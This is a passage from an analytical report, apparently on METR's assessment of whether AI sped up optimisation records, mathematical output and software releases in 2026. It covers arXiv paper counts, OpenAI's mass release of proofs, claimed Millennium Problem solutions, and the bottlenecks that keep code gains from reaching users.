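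METR found no comparable change in the records of optimisation work, in which researchers make an algorithm faster or better. The best of these records is for Stockfish, a chess program that outsiders test continually against a fixed opponent on fixed hardware. Stockfish has gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013, enough for each year's version to score 57 percent against the previous year's, and the pace did not change in 2026. A language model is credited in one accepted change, which made the program 0.6 percent faster.

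Several other records could not have shown a break in 2026 because they had no new readings. Gurobi, a company whose software solves integer programming problems such as scheduling, publishes its speed gains once a year. The last four, ending in 2025, were 13, 8.6, 13.1 and 0.6 percent. Another record tracks the exponent that describes how the work of multiplying two large matrices grows with their size. It fell from 2.8074 in 1969 to 2.3755 in 1990, but has fallen by only 0.0024 since 2010, and the latest improvement came in 2024. METR also found no new record in 2026 in the Hutter Prize, a contest to compress a fixed piece of Wikipedia. These records do show that AI had not produced an obvious breakthrough by August. AI set a few records in the NanoGPT training contest and a similar image recognition contest, but METR could not tell whether progress in either had sped up.

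METR found this surprising, because researchers had reported in January that a simple model could beat the best known result on all five optimisation problems they tried. It suggests that people may have spent less on optimisation problems than on vulnerabilities, that these problems may be harder for AI, or that companies may be keeping their improvements secret. The backlog could also explain part of the difference, because an old program contains many separate undiscovered flaws, while Stockfish's developers have to improve on a version that already includes every gain they have found.

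### Papers and results per paper

METR found that mathematics had probably accelerated, though the acceleration was hard to measure. The number of combinatorics papers on arXiv rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, an increase of about 12 percent a month. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026), which looked at arXiv two months before METR did, found little sign of a general acceleration.

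Brand examined arXiv's records for about the past 20 years and the full text of some 70,000 papers. Only the AI category had grown explosively, to more than four times its earlier size. Papers had no more figures, tables or theorems than before. Authors who had posted papers before 2020 were putting their names on more papers each year, but this was because teams had grown. When Brand divided the credit for each paper among its authors, output per person had not increased.

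Brand also checked whether mathematicians were using AI to catch mistakes. GPT-5.4 reviewed 4,800 proofs, and a stronger model reviewed some of them again. The error rate in 2025 was, if anything, slightly higher than in earlier years, and some of the errors were simple algebra mistakes. The test works even with an imperfect reviewer, because if authors had routinely asked a leading model to check their proofs before posting them, the proofs should contain fewer of the errors that such models can find.

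The two studies disagree mostly because they cover different dates. Brand's data run mostly to 2025, and METR's combinatorics count was flat then too, averaging 368 papers a month in 2025, almost the same as in January 2026. Mathematicians' use of AI also grew very quickly after Brand's data end. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* found that only 4 percent of mathematics papers on arXiv acknowledged using AI in April 2026. In August, 25 percent did, and 6 percent credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

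The measures differ as well. METR counted papers, while Brand mainly measured how much each paper contained. If the number of papers doubles and each has as many theorems as before, the total number of theorems doubles but Brand's measure stays flat. Flat results per paper would contradict an acceleration only if the number of papers were also flat, as it roughly was in most fields up to 2025.

Acknowledged AI use can't explain the whole rise in combinatorics papers unless it is more common there than in mathematics overall. About half of July's combinatorics papers were in excess of the 2025 average, but only a quarter of all mathematics papers acknowledged AI use a month later. Combinatorics may attract more AI use because its problems are often short to state, and many authors may have used AI without saying so. Some may also have rushed out unfinished work before a model could solve the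 same problem, which would have shifted papers into July from later months.

### The mathematical results of 2026

Counting solved problems from old lists avoids the trouble with thin papers, because the problems were chosen before AI could influence the choice. But most of the lists METR examined are too short to show a change of pace. The mathematician Ben Green's list of 100 open problems had 13 dated solutions from 2019 to 2025, just under two a year. By August 2026 mathematicians and AI had resolved two more problems and half of another. Even if the half counts as a full solution, the old rate would give about a 13 percent chance of three or more solutions in eight months.

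The mathematician Paul Erdős left many more problems, and solutions to them do seem to have sped up in 2026, with a large number credited to AI. METR had to guess most of the solution dates from the years of papers cited on a website that tracks the problems, and the site's maintainer warns against using it this way. By these dates, solutions also sped up in 2024, and METR has no good explanation for that.

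On 1 August, OpenAI published ten solutions in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. On 6 October, it released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, produced by an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63 percent of the problems were fully solved and another 27 percent were solved in special cases. Forty-two percent of the problems had a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

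*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from one prompt to a single AI agent. One exception concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The nontrivial zeros all lie in a vertical strip, and the Riemann hypothesis states that they are all on its centre line. Mathematicians had previously excluded them only from a narrowing sliver at each edge. OpenAI's model excluded them from an eighth of the strip on each side.

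Less than seven weeks later, on 20 November, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge published a proof of the whole Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean long and that independent mathematicians verified it with several checking programs. On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI had first solved that problem in September.

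Both are among the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. In August, METR had set this list aside as too sparse to be useful, because mathematicians had solved only one problem in 26 years. At that rate, the chance of two more being solved within three months is about 1 in 20,000. One solution is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but even if the true rate were five times higher, the chance would be only about 1 in 900. Any bias from picking the three months afterwards is smaller because the list was fixed a quarter of a century earlier and contains so few problems.

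Adding up the problems solved on several lists would exaggerate the change. The Riemann hypothesis is on the Millennium Prize list, David Hilbert's list from 1900 and Stephen Smale's from 1998, and the Navier–Stokes problem is on the Millennium and Smale lists. Solutions to these two problems would be counted as five.

### What a release of hundreds can show

On a monthly chart of solved problems, the October release would be an enormous spike. The release date shows when OpenAI published the proofs, not when its model found them. All 372 solutions came from one model, so for judging a trend they are closer to one data point than to 372. Some also depend on others in the release. One proves that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions, and that proof uses two of the other new results.

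The number of solutions also depends on how many problems a company tries. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems. The model therefore made progress on about 9 percent and fully solved about 6 percent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing cost of a result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues convert very roughly to between $100 and $1,000. If the failures cost as much as the successes, all the attempts together cost between $400,000 and $4 million. With twice the budget and another 4,000 problems of the same difficulty, OpenAI could have released about 740 results without improving the model.

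Success rates avoid this difficulty, but only when different models attempt the same problems. The programmer Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not report how many failures accompanied its ten results in August. theHigherGeometer (2026), a pseudonymous poster on a social network for mathematicians, repeated an unconfirmed rumour that the company had tried about 500 problems, which would be a success rate of 2 percent. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI had quoted a rate of 45 percent in another announcement before October. The figures of 2, 45 and 9 percent cannot establish a trend because each comes from a different set of problems.

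In August, the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki predicted that AI would settle about 99 percent of current open questions by the end of 2026, a remark METR quotes as an extreme view. In October, one of the strongest models in the world made no publishable progress on nine out of ten problems it was given.

Even on an agreed, fixed list of problems, the number solved could surge without a surge in ability. Suppose the difficulties of 4,000 problems follow a bell curve, and each new model is one standard deviation better than the last. As models improve from three standard deviations below the average problem to three above it, they solve 86 new problems, then 544, 1,365, 1,365, 544 and 86. Ability rises steadily, but solutions arrive in a burst, which ends because the remaining problems are few and hard. By contrast, the count on an open-ended list can rise indefinitely, because mathematicians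 can keep adding questions, including easy ones suited to AI.

A test of ability should give successive models the same problems and the same budget, and its results should be published whether or not the models succeed. Measuring the value of the output would require weighting the results, and no agreed weights exist. Leech and colleagues note that the October release covers 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, but AI systems drew up that ranking. They consider at least three of the results important enough to deserve a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. A simple count gives each of these the same weight as a special case of an obscure conjecture. Checking proofs by computer doesn't measure their value, because a correct proof can still be of no interest. Torres mentions a warning that future paper mills in mathematics will produce correct proofs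 instead of fraudulent ones.

Even the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is hard to value. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers came to more than 250,000 pages. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true but not why. They had hoped that a proof would bring new ideas for use elsewhere, but any such ideas may take years to extract.

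Public counts also miss work that companies choose not to publish. OpenAI put its 722 manuscripts in its own online repository, so arXiv's October total presumably leaves them out, although they would have added less than 2 percent to it. Secrecy matters more for algorithms, because a laboratory has a strong reason to keep a cheaper training method from competitors, whereas it gains from announcing that it has solved a famous problem. Anthropic has also limited how much one of its public models, Claude Fable 5, will help outsiders build frontier models. The flat public records of optimisation are therefore weak evidence about what happens inside the laboratories. Disclosures of vulnerabilities lag their discovery, since companies usually announce a flaw only after fixing it, so a rise in disclosures in spring may reflect a search that began in winter.

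### From code to released software

Software provides the best measurements of how much of a sudden increase in output reaches users. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang estimated AI's effect at several stages of programming. Brand reports that in their study, AI increased lines of code more than tenfold but software releases far less. Brand adds that a release is often not the last step, so the effect on new products and features may be even smaller.

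The steps that AI doesn't speed up limit how quickly software is released, just as they limit AI research. Suppose coding is 30 percent of the work behind a release, and the rest is deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and fixing. If AI makes coding ten times as fast and nothing else changes, releases rise by only 37 percent. The example is only illustrative, because the true share of coding is unknown and AI also helps with reviewing and testing. Google DeepMind reported a similar gap between the speedup of one step and that of the whole process. Its AlphaEvolve system sped up a frequently used calculation in training the Gemini models by 23 percent, which shortened training as a whole by 1 percent.

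Some of the shrinkage may only be delay, because programmers who started more projects in 2026 may release them in 2027. Releases would then catch up with code. But if the limit is the time people have for reviewing and deciding, the gap will last until AI takes over those tasks too. Brand thinks scientists face a similar limit, because they have to understand what a model has done before they build on it, and in many fields they have to run physical experiments.

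The last stage is sometimes the wrong one to judge by. When defenders find and fix a vulnerability before anyone attacks, the discovery was useful, but the count of exploited vulnerabilities doesn't rise. In mathematics, a result can be useful before anyone understands it. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and they became unconditional as soon as the proof passed its checks. The October result on the zeta function had no such effect on computing. It guarantees that certain algorithms work without random choices, but the versions that use random choices were already fast.
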